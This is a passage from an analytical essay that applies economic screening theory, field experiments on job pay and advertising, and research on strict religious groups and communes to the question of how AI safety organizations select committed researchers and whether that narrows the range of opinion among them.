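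In Spence's model the applicants act first. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied the opposite case, in which the side that lacks information offers a set of choices and learns from what people pick. Their insurers cannot tell careful customers from risky ones, though the customers know which they are. If an accident costs $10,000, and careful customers have a 10% chance of one and risky customers a 20% chance, full cover breaks even at $1,000 for a careful customer and $2,000 for a risky one. An insurer that sells full cover to everyone for $1,000 therefore loses an average of $1,000 on each risky customer who buys it.

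Charging everyone a price in between also fails. A rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower rate, which attracts careful customers because they expect to need cover less. They switch, leaving the first insurer with only the customers it loses money on. Only a pair of policies can last. One gives full cover for $2,000, and the other gives partial cover at the cheap rate, with so little cover that risky customers prefer the full policy. The insurer can then tell which type each customer is from the policy they choose.

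Under this sorting, careful customers go without full insurance, and risky customers are no better off for it. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if risky customers admitted their risk, everyone could do at least as well and some would do better. A committed researcher who takes a pay cut to prove her sincerity is in the careful customer's position, because she has to prove it only when insincere applicants don't identify themselves.

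Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the pair of policies can break down when risky customers are few. Careful customers would then rather pay slightly more to share one policy with them than accept partial cover. By the same reasoning, an employer gains little from a costly test when few applicants are insincere, and gains more once high pay has attracted more of them. This would fit the reports that Anthropic added its question about worthless stock only after its early years.

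Both theories hold only if the burden, minus whatever a person gets in return, is lighter for the people the employer wants than for everyone else.

### Why a question is a weaker test than a pay cut

A pay cut can meet this condition because only a researcher who cares about the work gets something in return for the lost income. An applicant who merely tells an interviewer that she would accept a loss gives up nothing by saying so. Spence starts from the problem that when people have little incentive to report truthfully, information has to come from something other than their reports.

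Many people dislike lying, and some who lie get caught. Let k stand for the effort, discomfort and risk of exposure an uncommitted applicant faces in giving a convincing answer, and let B stand for how much more he values the job than his next best option. He will bluff if B is greater than k. If the job raises his income by $200,000 a year, his discomfort would have to be very great to stop him.

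However, k depends on how honest people are, not on how committed they are. Among uncommitted candidates, a question about sacrifice screens out only those who are unwilling to lie. The candidate who reported telling Anthropic's interviewer that a fall to zero would not make them happy may have been more truthful than some of the people who passed.

Coaching lowers k. Suppose a $4,000 course raises an uncommitted applicant's chance of getting that job from 10% to 20%. The extra chance is worth $20,000 in the first year alone, far more than the course costs, so he has good reason to buy it. Coaching can also help committed people who express themselves badly, which makes the interview more accurate for them. But someone who already believes the right answer has less to learn from a coach than someone who doesn't, so on balance coaching probably weakens the test.

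Employers can do better by asking about past sacrifices, such as volunteering for two years or leaving a well-paid job for a worse-paid one. Interviewers can often check these claims. Such questions have their own bias, because people with money or free time have had more chances to make these sacrifices.

### Belief multiplied by zeal

Even a real pay cut measures belief only indirectly. Take a candidate who believes with probability p that an organization's work matters. She values success at V dollars a year, meaning that she would give up V in annual pay if she were certain that the work mattered. The job pays G dollars a year less than her best alternative. She joins if

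pV ≥ G

Suppose a candidate values success at $1,000,000 and must take a $200,000 pay cut to join. She joins if she thinks the probability of success is at least 0.2. A more doubtful candidate who puts the probability at 0.1 but values success at $3,000,000 also joins, because 0.1 × $3,000,000 is $300,000. A more confident candidate who puts it at 0.5 but values success at $300,000 stays away, because 0.5 × $300,000 is only $150,000. The pay cut therefore selects for belief multiplied by zeal, and an employer who sees only that a person accepted cannot separate the two.

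For example, suppose there are four equal groups of candidates, one for each combination of a belief of 0.1 or 0.5 and a V of $300,000 or $3,000,000. The candidates' average belief is 0.30.

| Annual pay given up (G) | Who joins | Average belief of those who join |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | All four groups | 0.30 |
| $100,000 | All except the doubters with low V | 0.37 |
| $200,000 | Doubters and believers with high V | 0.30 |
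| $400,000 | Believers with high V | 0.50 |

With a pay cut of $200,000, the recruits are all zealous, but they hold the same mixture of beliefs as the people who never applied. A larger cut leaves only believers, while a smaller one raises the share of believers without removing the doubters. These results depend on the numbers and on the assumption that belief and zeal are unrelated. If people who think the work matters also tend to care most, a pay cut selects for both.

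The probability p depends on both the risk of catastrophe and the chance that the organization's work would avert it, so a person who thinks AI is very dangerous may still have a low p. Suppose one candidate puts the risk at 90% but gives the work only a 10% chance of averting catastrophe, so that p is 0.09. Another puts the risk at 30% and gives the work a 70% chance, so that p is 0.21. With V at $1,000,000 and G at $200,000, the less worried candidate joins and the more worried one does not. A costly job in AI safety may therefore select for hope about the employer's approach as much as for fear of AI, and such hope is closer than fear to an opinion about research agendas.

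Money matters more to some people than to others. We can allow for this by multiplying G by a factor that is 1 for someone with comfortable savings and, say, 3 for someone with debts and two children. If V is $1,000,000 and the pay cut is $200,000, the saver joins if p is at least 0.2, but the parent joins only if p is at least 0.6. A parent with p at 0.5 therefore turns the job down, while a saver with p at 0.3 takes it. Employers who treat acceptance as a sign of commitment will partly be selecting people with savings and few dependants.

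Outside offers have a similar effect. An engineer who gives up $400,000 needs a p of 0.4, while a colleague who gives up $200,000 needs 0.2, so an employer learns more about commitment from the engineer's decision to join.

When G reaches zero, the condition holds for everyone, including people who think the work is worthless. If the job pays more than the alternatives, G is negative and even a mild critic of the mission gains by joining. The salary then does not sort applicants by commitment, and any remaining sorting has to come from the interview, the employer's reputation or the applicant's conscience. People who think the work does harm have a negative V, and their conscience may lead them to refuse even a well-paid job.

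### Matching people to missions

An employer may want committed staff because they work harder without extra pay, not because it wants them to agree. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) worked out when this happens in organizations such as schools, hospitals and charities, whose missions some workers value for their own sake.

In their model, a manager hires a worker for a project. The project's chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, and effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the manager and θ to the worker, not counting any bonus b that the manager pays if the project succeeds. The worker chooses effort equal to b + θ. If the worker has no good alternative job and cares less than the manager does, the best bonus for the manager is (π − θ)/2, so effort is (π + θ)/2.

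Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the manager. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who prefers a different mission but values this one a little (θ = 0.1) gets 0.25 and succeeds 35% of the time. A worker who shares the mission (θ = 0.3) gets 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. Better outside offers reduce the manager's saving on the worker who shares the mission, because the manager must then raise the bonus to keep that worker.

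Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see which mission everyone else prefers. Their model therefore explains why an employer would want staff who share its mission, but not how it could identify them. Spence addresses that problem, as do Rothschild and Stiglitz.

The model also applies to differences of opinion, because a preference about missions can be a preference about methods. Its examples include doctors who disagree about how to treat patients and teachers who want to teach different curriculums. When several missions are on offer, workers sort themselves into organizations that suit them, and every organization becomes more productive than if all had to adopt one compromise. A reader of *Field-Building and Deep Models* proposed this arrangement, with similar views within each organization and different views across organizations.

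Matching has a drawback even in the model, because a manager has to consider whether a change of direction will dishearten the staff. Suppose a new approach would raise the value of success to the manager from 0.6 to 0.7 but lower its value to the worker from 0.3 to 0.15. The total falls from 0.9 to 0.85, so the manager does better by keeping the old approach, even though she values the new one more. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. For the same reason, an alignment organization that recruited people for their enthusiasm about one research agenda could find it hard to drop that agenda, even if nobody there is closed-minded.

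### When employers changed the pay or the advertisement

Several research teams have tested these ideas by randomly varying what real employers told potential applicants. Frederico Finan, an economist who worked on one of the experiments, told Stanford GSB (2013) that the fear behind them was that an offer of $100,000 would attract people who are "in it for the wrong reasons". Effective altruists who favour moderate salaries share that fear.

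The experiment that most favours low pay took place in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women in rural villages to visit households, give basic health advice and check on pregnant women. It paid no salary, but the women could earn money by selling soap, salt and other goods. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports that advertising higher earnings made the job look less useful to the community and discouraged the most public-spirited women from applying.

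Her design used the large differences in what BRAC's existing health promoters earned. Recruiters in 315 communities truthfully told candidates the highest, average or lowest earnings, chosen at random. According to a summary published by a BRAC research institute, there were 4,863 potential applicants, all women, and the promise of higher earnings increased applications by 36%. In the version of the study in her thesis, *Essays in Development*, women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they heard the highest figure as when they heard the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to apply.

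BRAC then hired 301 women by the same criteria everywhere. Deserranno gave the recruits a chance to donate privately to a public health charity, and those recruited with the highest earnings figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. The more public-spirited recruits also visited more households and stayed in the job longer, so BRAC had no reason to prefer the people whom high earnings attracted.

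To find out why, Deserranno ran a separate experiment with more than 6,800 people in 231 other communities, asking them what they thought of the job. Those who heard the highest pay figure were 17% more likely to see it as a way of making money than as a way of improving health. They also expected to spend more of their time selling, but their expectations about hours and difficulty did not change. Neither BRAC nor the job had existed in these villages before, so people used the pay to guess what kind of job it was.

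A study in Mexico had the opposite result. In 2011 the federal government was hiring 350 agents to work in poor and often violent municipalities and find out what public services people lacked. For *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) had it advertise a salary of 5,000 pesos a month at 65 of its 106 recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. In all, 2,254 people applied. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the details in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

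Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their last job. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, which covered traits such as compassion and a belief in social justice. The higher salary raised the share of people who accepted an offer by 15 percentage points, from about 43%. These results count against using low pay as a test, because the lower salary attracted fewer and less able people who were, if anything, slightly less motivated.

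Dal Bó and colleagues show with a model that a higher salary can either lower or raise the average public spirit of applicants. If ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population, a higher salary lowers it, because people need less public spirit to find the job worthwhile. But public-spirited people may also be more able, and so have better offers elsewhere. If those offers outweigh their greater love of public work, they apply only if the salary is high enough.

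When Zambia's government created a civil service post for health workers in remote areas, it varied what it said about the job's prospects, but not the pay. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group told people to "boost your career" and mentioned future jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other group asked whether people wanted to serve their community. The posters were otherwise the same, and neither version gave a salary.

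Of 2,457 applicants, 1,585 came to an interview and answered questions about their ambitions and their ties to the community. The researchers measured public spirit by asking whether applicants expected to stay in the community, and by having them choose among pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Applicants who had seen the career poster had better exam results and were more ambitious. They scored lower on public spirit on average (2.34 against 2.51), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

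The gap also appeared only among weaker candidates. Those with the best exam results were about equally public-spirited whichever poster they had seen, although the samples were too small to settle this. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone who could do well in business gives up a lot by taking a modest post in a village health service, so she will take it only if she cares a lot about the village, whatever the poster promises. The local panels that chose the recruits gave most weight to skills, so they hired mainly from the stronger candidates. Had they drawn names at random, the career poster might have left them with less public-spirited recruits.

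All recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work had to come from who had applied. Those who had answered the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

Ashraf and colleagues also tracked what the recruits thought the job offered by having them divide fifty beans among cards that named its benefits. On arrival, people recruited with the career poster put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others. Twenty-two months later, after the training, the two groups' answers no longer differed. The exercise measured perceptions of the job, not moral values, but it shows that a difference in outlook created by recruitment can disappear within two years.

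### Why the results differ

Deserranno thinks familiarity explains much of the disagreement. The recruiters in Mexico and Zambia were governments that people already knew, offering salaried posts with one kind of task, so applicants learned little about the work from higher pay or better prospects. In Uganda, applicants did not know the employer, and the job mixed health care with shopkeeping. If she is right, a high salary would be more likely to deter committed people from applying to a new and obscure AI safety group than to a company whose work they have read about for years.

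The studies also measured motivation differently. In Uganda, Deserranno relied partly on what people had done, such as volunteering, and on whether they gave away real money. In Mexico, applicants answered the questions on public service during an exam for the job itself, so anybody who wanted the job had a reason to sound public-spirited, and a bigger salary strengthened that reason. The slightly higher scores at the better-paying sites may therefore partly reflect exaggeration. The Zambian measures were also statements by people hoping to be hired. With so few experiments, nobody can say how much of the disagreement this accounts for, but the clearest evidence that higher pay discourages motivated applicants comes from the Ugandan study, which measured behaviour.

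The other difference is whom the employers chose. A salary changes who applies, but an organization hires only a few of the applicants. Zambian panels that picked the most skilled candidates largely avoided the drop in public spirit found among lower-ranked applicants. BRAC also looked for candidates who cared about their communities, but it still ended up with less public-spirited recruits in the villages that had heard the highest earnings figures, because many of the people it would have preferred had not applied.

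The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI safety. Health promoters in Ugandan villages and community agents in Mexico have little in common with machine-learning researchers, whose alternatives may include some of the best-paid jobs in the world. But the effect of pay still depends on what applicants infer from it, whether abler applicants also tend to be more committed, and how the employer chooses among them.

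### When the application itself is the cost

Some employers make applying burdensome, hoping only serious candidates will persist. This works only if applying is easier for the people they want. But *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) found that applying for jobs in Ethiopia was expensive, and that it was more expensive for more able jobseekers.

J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes an experiment with an employer in Addis Ababa that was hiring clerks. Researchers randomly divided the 4,689 people who telephoned about the job into three groups. One group heard that the job paid 1,600 birr a month, or about $74. Another heard the same salary and was offered 100 birr, about $4.50, for coming to take the employer's tests. The third group heard that the job paid 3,200 birr a month.

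Without an extra offer, 41% of callers applied. The small payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points, and doubling the salary raised it by 18.7. Both offers attracted applicants who scored higher on cognitive tests, by similar amounts, although the doubled salary cost sixteen times as much for a single month of employment. Most of the gain from the small payment came from women, unemployed people and those with little work experience. So the expense of applying had kept out capable people who usually did badly in the job market.

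According to Abebe and colleagues, abler job seekers find applying harder because able people who can easily afford to apply soon find work and stop looking. The able people still looking tend to be those who cannot afford many applications.

The researchers also asked recruiters to predict these results. J-PAL reports that 66% of managers underestimated the test scores of the people the payment attracted, and Caria, writing on the World Bank's blog, suggests that this may be why so few firms pay people to apply. Spence's theory may explain why experience does not correct this mistake. An employer revises its beliefs by seeing how its recruits turn out, but it gets no such information about people who chose not to apply, so Spence warned that mistaken beliefs about them could last indefinitely. An AI safety organization that thinks a long, demanding application puts off only the half-hearted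 has the same problem, because it doesn't see how the people who were put off would have performed.

The Ethiopian employer wanted clerical ability, and the researchers did not test for devotion to a cause. A burdensome application could still select for devotion while driving away able applicants. It would select for devotion less well among people who are short of time or money, for the same reason a pay cut does.

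### Warnings and appeals to the mission

Psychologists who study recruitment call a frank account of a job's drawbacks a *realistic job preview*, and it is the closest thing in ordinary hiring to a warning that the work will be hard. Jean Phillips pooled forty studies of these previews in *Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Multiple Organizational Outcomes* (1998) and found that their effects, including those on how many people later quit, were small. David Earnest, David Allen and Ronald Landis studied what causes these effects in *Mechanisms Linking Realistic Job Previews with Turnover* (2011), and found most support for the explanation that a frank employer seems honest. If so, a warning keeps staff partly because they trust whoever gave it, and not because it drove the wrong people away.

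The Ugandan experiment allows a rough comparison of these two effects, because telling candidates about the lowest earnings was a kind of warning. Over two years, 27% of recruits left. Those told the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to leave than those told the lowest. When Deserranno controlled for how public-spirited the recruits were, the differences between the groups shrank by 40% and were no longer statistically significant. So a good part of the benefit seems to have come from who applied, and the rest may have come from sparing people a disappointment.

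An employer can also try to attract committed people by describing its mission, as the Zambian government did with its community poster. That poster drew applicants who were perhaps a little more public-spirited on average, but the people hired from the other group did more for their communities. Later evidence from Sierra Leone is no more encouraging. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied ways to improve the work of agricultural advisers there after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. They report "no good news" about recruitment, although financial incentives and community monitoring both had an effect and did little to crowd out other motives.

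These experiments measured ability, public spirit, performance and how long people stayed. When researchers asked about beliefs, they asked what people thought the job was like, not whether they thought its approach was right. A Zambian health worker devoted to her village could hold any opinion about how to prevent malaria. To learn whether a pay cut or a warning narrows the range of opinion among alignment researchers, an employer would have to vary it randomly across job advertisements and record the risk estimates and preferred research agendas of everyone who saw them, including those who didn't apply.

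## What strict groups show about cost, commitment and agreement

Some religious groups ask far more of their members than any AI safety employer asks of its staff. Jehovah's Witnesses spend much of their free time preaching, Latter-day Saints give up alcohol, tobacco, coffee and tea, and Hasidic Jews wear distinctive clothes. Such *strict groups* demand visible sacrifice or unusual conduct, and many of them thrive. The usual explanation is that sacrifice keeps out people who would take more than they give. This explains fairly well how hard members work, but it was never meant to explain whether they think alike.

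### How sacrifice can help a group

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treated religion as a *club good*, which members produce and enjoy together. A service is livelier when the rest of the congregation sings, so what each person gets out of it depends on how much she takes part and on how much everyone else does. Michael Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, writes the relationship as

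K = R^α × Q^(1−α)

where K is a member's benefit, R is her own participation, Q is (in the simplest case) the average participation of the others, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is one half, so the benefit is √(RQ). If everyone puts in four hours a week, each member gets √16, or 4. Someone who puts in one hour while the others average four gets √4, or 2, which is half the benefit for a quarter of the effort. She is a *free rider*, someone who enjoys what a group produces while contributing little. If half of the others copy her, their average falls to 2.5 hours, and a member who still puts in four hours gets only about 3.2, so some of the diligent members will cut back too.

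A church cannot easily deal with free riders directly, because nobody can measure how fervently a person prays, and a church that wants converts can hardly turn strangers away. But its members can see whether someone drinks coffee or wears ordinary clothes. Iannaccone argued that rules about such visible behavior reduce free riding in two ways, which *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) calls screening and substitution.

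Screening keeps out half-committed people. They get too little from the group to put up with the stigma, so they stay away, much as the less productive workers in Spence's model go without education. Through substitution, members who are forbidden to drink or go to parties get less out of an evening elsewhere and so spend more evenings with the group.

A researcher who knows only the average time members give cannot tell the two apart. Suppose that in a congregation of ten, five people give six hours a week and five give two, an average of four. If a new rule drives out the five who give two hours, the average rises to six, although nobody has changed their habits. If everyone stays and gives two more hours because they have less to do elsewhere, the average also rises to six.

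The model predicts that strict groups will have higher average contributions, fewer members who give almost nothing, and members who get more out of belonging, but it makes no prediction about doctrine. Iannaccone did not assume any special religious motive, and he extended the analysis to fraternities, political parties, work groups and families. Bryan Caplan criticized this breadth in *The Debate*, telling Iannaccone that his theory was about group membership, not religion, because it left out doctrine, the most obvious difference between a church and a fraternity. Caplan is right that this limits what the model can explain about agreement. The model would fit a strict church equally well whether its members shared every opinion or argued about theology every week, as long as they attended.

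Carvalho suggests that a strange idea can itself work as an entry cost, because people differ in how easily they can entertain it. In his model, people prefer the company of their own type, which may be defined by no more than a taste in music or a shared background. If a minority type forms a small group that runs well because small groups have less free riding, people of the majority type will want to join for the benefits. A moderate cost of belonging deters them but keeps the minority, who value the company more. The rarer the type, the higher the cost has to be. People may therefore join a group with exotic beliefs because they can entertain those beliefs easily and know that only people like themselves can.

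Carvalho's argument could apply to some AI safety hiring. Someone who grew up on science fiction and internet forums may find it easy to spend lunch discussing the probability of human extinction, while someone equally worried about AI who came to it through labour law may find it tiresome. A group that sorts people this way ends up with members who have similar backgrounds, whether or not they are deeply committed. But the argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it on research organizations.

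### Whether strict churches are strong

Iannaccone's *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) compared American denominations that experts had rated for strictness. Members of the stricter ones attended more often, gave a larger share of their income and belonged to fewer outside organizations. Michael McBride's *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (2014) reports data on giving for 1987 to 1989 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

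| Denomination | People surveyed | Average gift per year | Average share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All strict denominations** | 581 | $839 | 3.4% |
| Latter-day Saints | 79 | $1,713 | 6.2% |
| Assemblies of God | 33 | $914 | 5.0% |
| Southern Baptists | 375 | $734 | 3.0% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 29 | $304 | 2.0% |
| **All other Protestant denominations** | 560 | $473 | 2.2% |
| Presbyterians | 104 | $722 | 2.5% |
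| Episcopalians | 76 | $413 | 3.5% |
| United Methodists | 251 | $380 | 1.9% |

The totals fit the model, and a smaller share of the giving in strict denominations came from a few generous people. Individual denominations fit less well. Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the strictest groups in the table, gave less money than Presbyterians, presumably because their church asks mainly for their time. Episcopalians gave a larger share of their income than Southern Baptists. In a 1988 survey that asked people to grade how well their church met their spiritual needs, members of strict churches gave an average of 3.19, where an A counts as 4, and members of other churches gave 2.82. McBride calls all this only suggestive, since people choose their churches and some of the samples are tiny.

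The sociologist Gerald Marwell titled his 1996 comment on the original study *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*, and there are good grounds for both doubts. In the congregation of ten, driving out the five least active members raises average participation from four hours to six but cuts the total from 40 hours to 30, so the church becomes weaker if strength means what a group can get done. The cause is also uncertain, because devout people may set themselves strict rules, in which case the commitment came before the strictness.

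Iannaccone published a reply to Marwell, but his answer to another set of critics is more useful for judging the evidence. Olson and Perl (2001) report in *Variations in strictness and religious commitment within and among five denominations* that most earlier tests compared congregations within a single denomination and found little support for his claims. Iannaccone responded that strictness belongs mainly to denominations, so congregations within one differ too little for the effect to show. This is a reasonable reply, and McBride counts Olson and Perl's own results among the evidence that members of strict churches give more. But denominations also differ in theology, history, region and social class, any of which might explain the giving. It is fairly well established that strict denominations have more committed members, but less certain that strictness is the cause. Comparing a safety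 organization that has a demanding interview with one that does not would raise the same difficulty.

McBride objects that churches need to admit some free riders. People become willing to contribute by taking part, as they learn the doctrine, make friends and grow used to the customs, so a church that admitted only contributors would run out of them. In his view, churches accept free riders at the risk that some will never contribute. He points out that nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preach each month, while a similar number of people attend meetings without preaching. Latter-day Saint bishops arrange home visits and other help for members they know give little.

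McBride retains the screening theory. He thinks strict rules keep out the people least likely ever to contribute, and that a church then puts up with the rest for a while. The strictest groups, such as the Amish, hardly seek converts and invest in their own children.

AI safety has no children born into it, so it must recruit adults. It also has campus groups, reading courses and paid fellowships, where newcomers can learn the field's ideas before they have to give much in return. Employers can then be demanding because others have already trained the applicants. Ahmed's imaginary student, who held the expected views long before any interview, is a product of this kind of training.

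### Communes and fraternities

Communes allow a harder test than churches because they have to get people to work together every day and often fail. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed, such as giving up possessions, meat, alcohol or sex. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifice from their members survived longer, but among secular communes the amount of sacrifice made no difference to survival.

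Religious communes with more rules might have lasted longer simply because older communes had more time to add rules. But secular communes had the same opportunity and did not show this pattern. The difference may be because religious communes promise a reward in the next life, so their members never see the promise fail, as the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can tell when they are not getting it.

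Research on more recent communes gives less support to the idea that demanding sacrifices of members helps a commune last. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 American communes from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. Of the communes that charged a fee to join, 88% survived, compared with 83% of those that did not, and requiring members to share income made almost no difference. When the researchers controlled for other characteristics, only size, age and ownership of the land predicted survival. Religion did not, although 86% of religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the rest.

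These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they look. Only 233 communes supplied enough information for the full analysis. A joining fee was estimated to double the odds of survival, but so few communes closed that the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Income sharing was estimated to lower the odds. Bader and colleagues also had no measure of how strict each commune's beliefs were, and a joining fee is a poor proxy for a demand such as celibacy.

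*Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared eleven secular groups, including four American student fraternities, whose initiations can be harsh. The fraternities demanded more of their members than the social clubs did, but their members did not trust one another more. The more demanding fraternities also had no more trust than the less demanding ones. The researchers suggest that such demands build trust only when a group combines them with repeated rituals and supernatural beliefs. Eleven groups is a small sample, but the result agrees with the commune records.

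### Costly groups without a doctrine

A laboratory experiment had a different result. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013), students at George Mason University played an anonymous game in groups of four. Each player had ten tokens. A token she kept earned her 1 experimental dollar, and a token she gave to the group earned each of the four members 0.40, or 1.60 in all. The group earns the most when everyone gives all their tokens, but any one player earns more by keeping hers.

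In the costly version, players first chose how much a kept token would be worth to them, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The experimenters ranked the choices, put players with similar choices together in groups of four, and gave every member the group's average value. Nobody received the money that players gave up by choosing a lower value. Even at 0.55, a player earned more by keeping a token than by giving it, so a selfish player still had no reason to give.

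A 2010 version of the study reports on 120 players. In the first costly round, players in the costliest groups (0.65 or less) gave an average of 7 tokens, while those in the cheapest groups gave 1.9. *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (2013), the researchers' later summary, reports even higher giving in the costliest groups, about 85% of what players had.

Aimone and colleagues then tried to separate screening from substitution, and found that the cost did screen out free riders. Half the players had started with the ordinary game, in which they also stated how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Twelve of them were free riders, who would give almost nothing whatever the others gave, and none of the twelve later chose a costly group. Another 25 were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more, and 56% of them chose one.

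The experimenters also assigned 40 other people to groups at random. Those assigned to the costliest groups gave 4.1 tokens in the first round, compared with 7 among people who had chosen such groups. The effect of the cost on people who had not chosen it is less clear. In the first round, those assigned to the least costly groups gave slightly more than those assigned to the costliest (4.5 tokens against 4.1), which is the opposite of what substitution predicts. In a later round, those in the least costly groups gave much less (1.8 against 4.4). Each of these averages comes from sixteen people or fewer, so the experiment is better evidence of screening than of substitution.

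Free riders still made up 9% of the members of costly groups, compared with 41% elsewhere. A free rider who joined a costly group came out ahead only about half the time, because she bore a certain cost without knowing whether the others would be generous. This risk limits infiltration in the researchers' model. An insincere recruit to a company that pays well doesn't face this risk, because she gets her salary whatever her colleagues do.

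The players had no creed, leader or shared history, and did not know who else was in their group. Aimone and colleagues conclude that sacrifice can work without a particular set of beliefs. This supports the protective view of hiring, since sacrifice can apparently select for willingness to contribute without selecting for agreement. It does not explain why secular communes and fraternities fared differently. One possible reason is that the laboratory cost applied to every token a player kept, so it directly affected her choice between herself and the group. Harsh treatment in a fraternity member's first term is over by the time he decides how much to help his brothers, and it may select for tolerance of humiliation instead of willingness to cooperate.

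### Who went to Mississippi

None of these studies recorded what people believed before they faced the demands of membership. The sociologist Doug McAdam came closer in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), a study of the Freedom Summer campaign. In 1964 civil rights organizations recruited students, most of them white northerners, to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. Volunteers had to support themselves and risked arrest and beatings. Within days of the campaign's start, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three of its workers.

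McAdam found the original application forms. Of the applicants the organizers had accepted, 720 went to Mississippi and 239 withdrew. Because everyone had filled in the same form before the summer began, he could compare the two groups without relying on memory. This is close to an ideal record of a deterrent's effect, since everyone faced the same danger and a quarter withdrew.

The applicants who took part belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger ties to other volunteers than those who withdrew. Attitudes did not explain who went, because those who withdrew had written about the campaign's aims with as much conviction. The form asked applicants to list people who should hear about their summer, and participants were far more likely than those who withdrew to have close friends who were also going.

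Attitudes may still matter despite this result. Students who were indifferent to civil rights never applied, so McAdam was comparing enthusiasts with each other. The applicants also wrote their statements to impress the organizers, which would tend to hide differences in their attitudes. And he could not be sure whether having friends in the movement made people braver, or whether brave people had already made friends there.

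Still, a safety organization's shortlist probably resembles his sample, since most people on it already think that AI is dangerous and want to help. If a further deterrent affects them as the danger in Mississippi affected the volunteers, it will change the spread of their opinions little and favour people with friends in the field and a record of similar work. The study also gives some support to asking applicants about past sacrifices, since past activism distinguished those who went from those who didn't. But it suggests that such questions partly measure how well connected an applicant is.

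Benjamin Zablocki, whose work Bader and colleagues cite, found that the best single predictor of whether members would leave a commune was how much love they received from other members.

### How far a safety organization resembles a strict group

A safety organization's aims are secular, so the evidence from communes and fraternities suggests that demanding sacrifices from members would help it less than it helps a religious group. But its goal, like a religious one, is distant and progress towards it is hard to see. Members of a secular commune could see that the harvest was poor or that the neighbours were quarrelling, whereas people working to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot easily see whether they are succeeding, so disappointment may not drive them away as quickly. This comparison is only a guess, since no one has tested whether a distant secular goal can hold people together as a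 promised afterlife seems to.

High pay is a bigger difference. Makowsky simulated people with different wages choosing among groups with different demands, and found that sacrifice put off high earners, who had the most money to give. Moderate groups did well by balancing this loss against the extra effort that sacrifice brings. In related work, Carvalho and his fellow economist Mark Koyama concluded that a group whose members earn little depends on their time and gains from rules that make outside life unrewarding. If members could earn a lot, the group does better to relax the rules and accept their donations. Carvalho and Koyama used this to explain why a liberal Reform movement arose among Jews in nineteenth-century Germany while ultra-Orthodoxy arose in Eastern Europe.

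Effective altruism, whose well-paid members often give away part of their income, fits the second case fairly well, and so does Anthropic's offer to match its employees' donations. But an AI company mostly wants its researchers' time, which it buys with a salary. It therefore has little need for substitution, but it loses the screening by paying well.

Researchers can also leave easily. A strict group makes outside life less attractive, so a member who loses faith has less to go back to. A few years at a leading AI company presumably do the opposite, by making a researcher more valuable to its rivals. Easy exit could reduce the variety of opinion in an organization if the people who come to disagree are the ones who leave. It could also spread dissenters through the field instead of silencing them. The closest thing to a barrier is the shares an employee would forfeit by leaving, which give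 sceptics and believers equal reason to stay.

Iannaccone's theory of strict groups starts from the difficulty of telling who is contributing, but employers can observe their staff far better than a congregation can observe its members. METR can watch a candidate work for several weeks before hiring her, and any employer can read a researcher's code and dismiss her if she does nothing. With less free riding to prevent, an organization has less to gain from a test of sacrifice. However, a manager may not notice when a researcher chooses poor questions, which is what advocates of moderate salaries worry about. The theory applies best to research in such cases.

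The theory is least helpful on work that depends on finding errors. In the model and the laboratory game, everyone contributes the same thing and more of it is always better. Carvalho opens his account of religious clubs with the hippies who gathered in San Francisco in 1967, and the free riders who arrived the next year and spread "an infectious lack of faith in the movement's mission". It may be sensible for a commune to treat doubt as a symptom of free riding, but in a research group the person with doubts may be the one working hardest. If she persuades her colleagues that their main agenda rests on a mistake, she may contribute more than anyone, even though for months she seemed only to be holding them up.

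## How far selection on one belief narrows others

A perfect test of commitment could fill an organization with people who agree about its mission but disagree about everything else. How much the test narrows the range of other opinions depends mainly on how strongly those opinions correlate with commitment among applicants.

### Selecting on commitment alone

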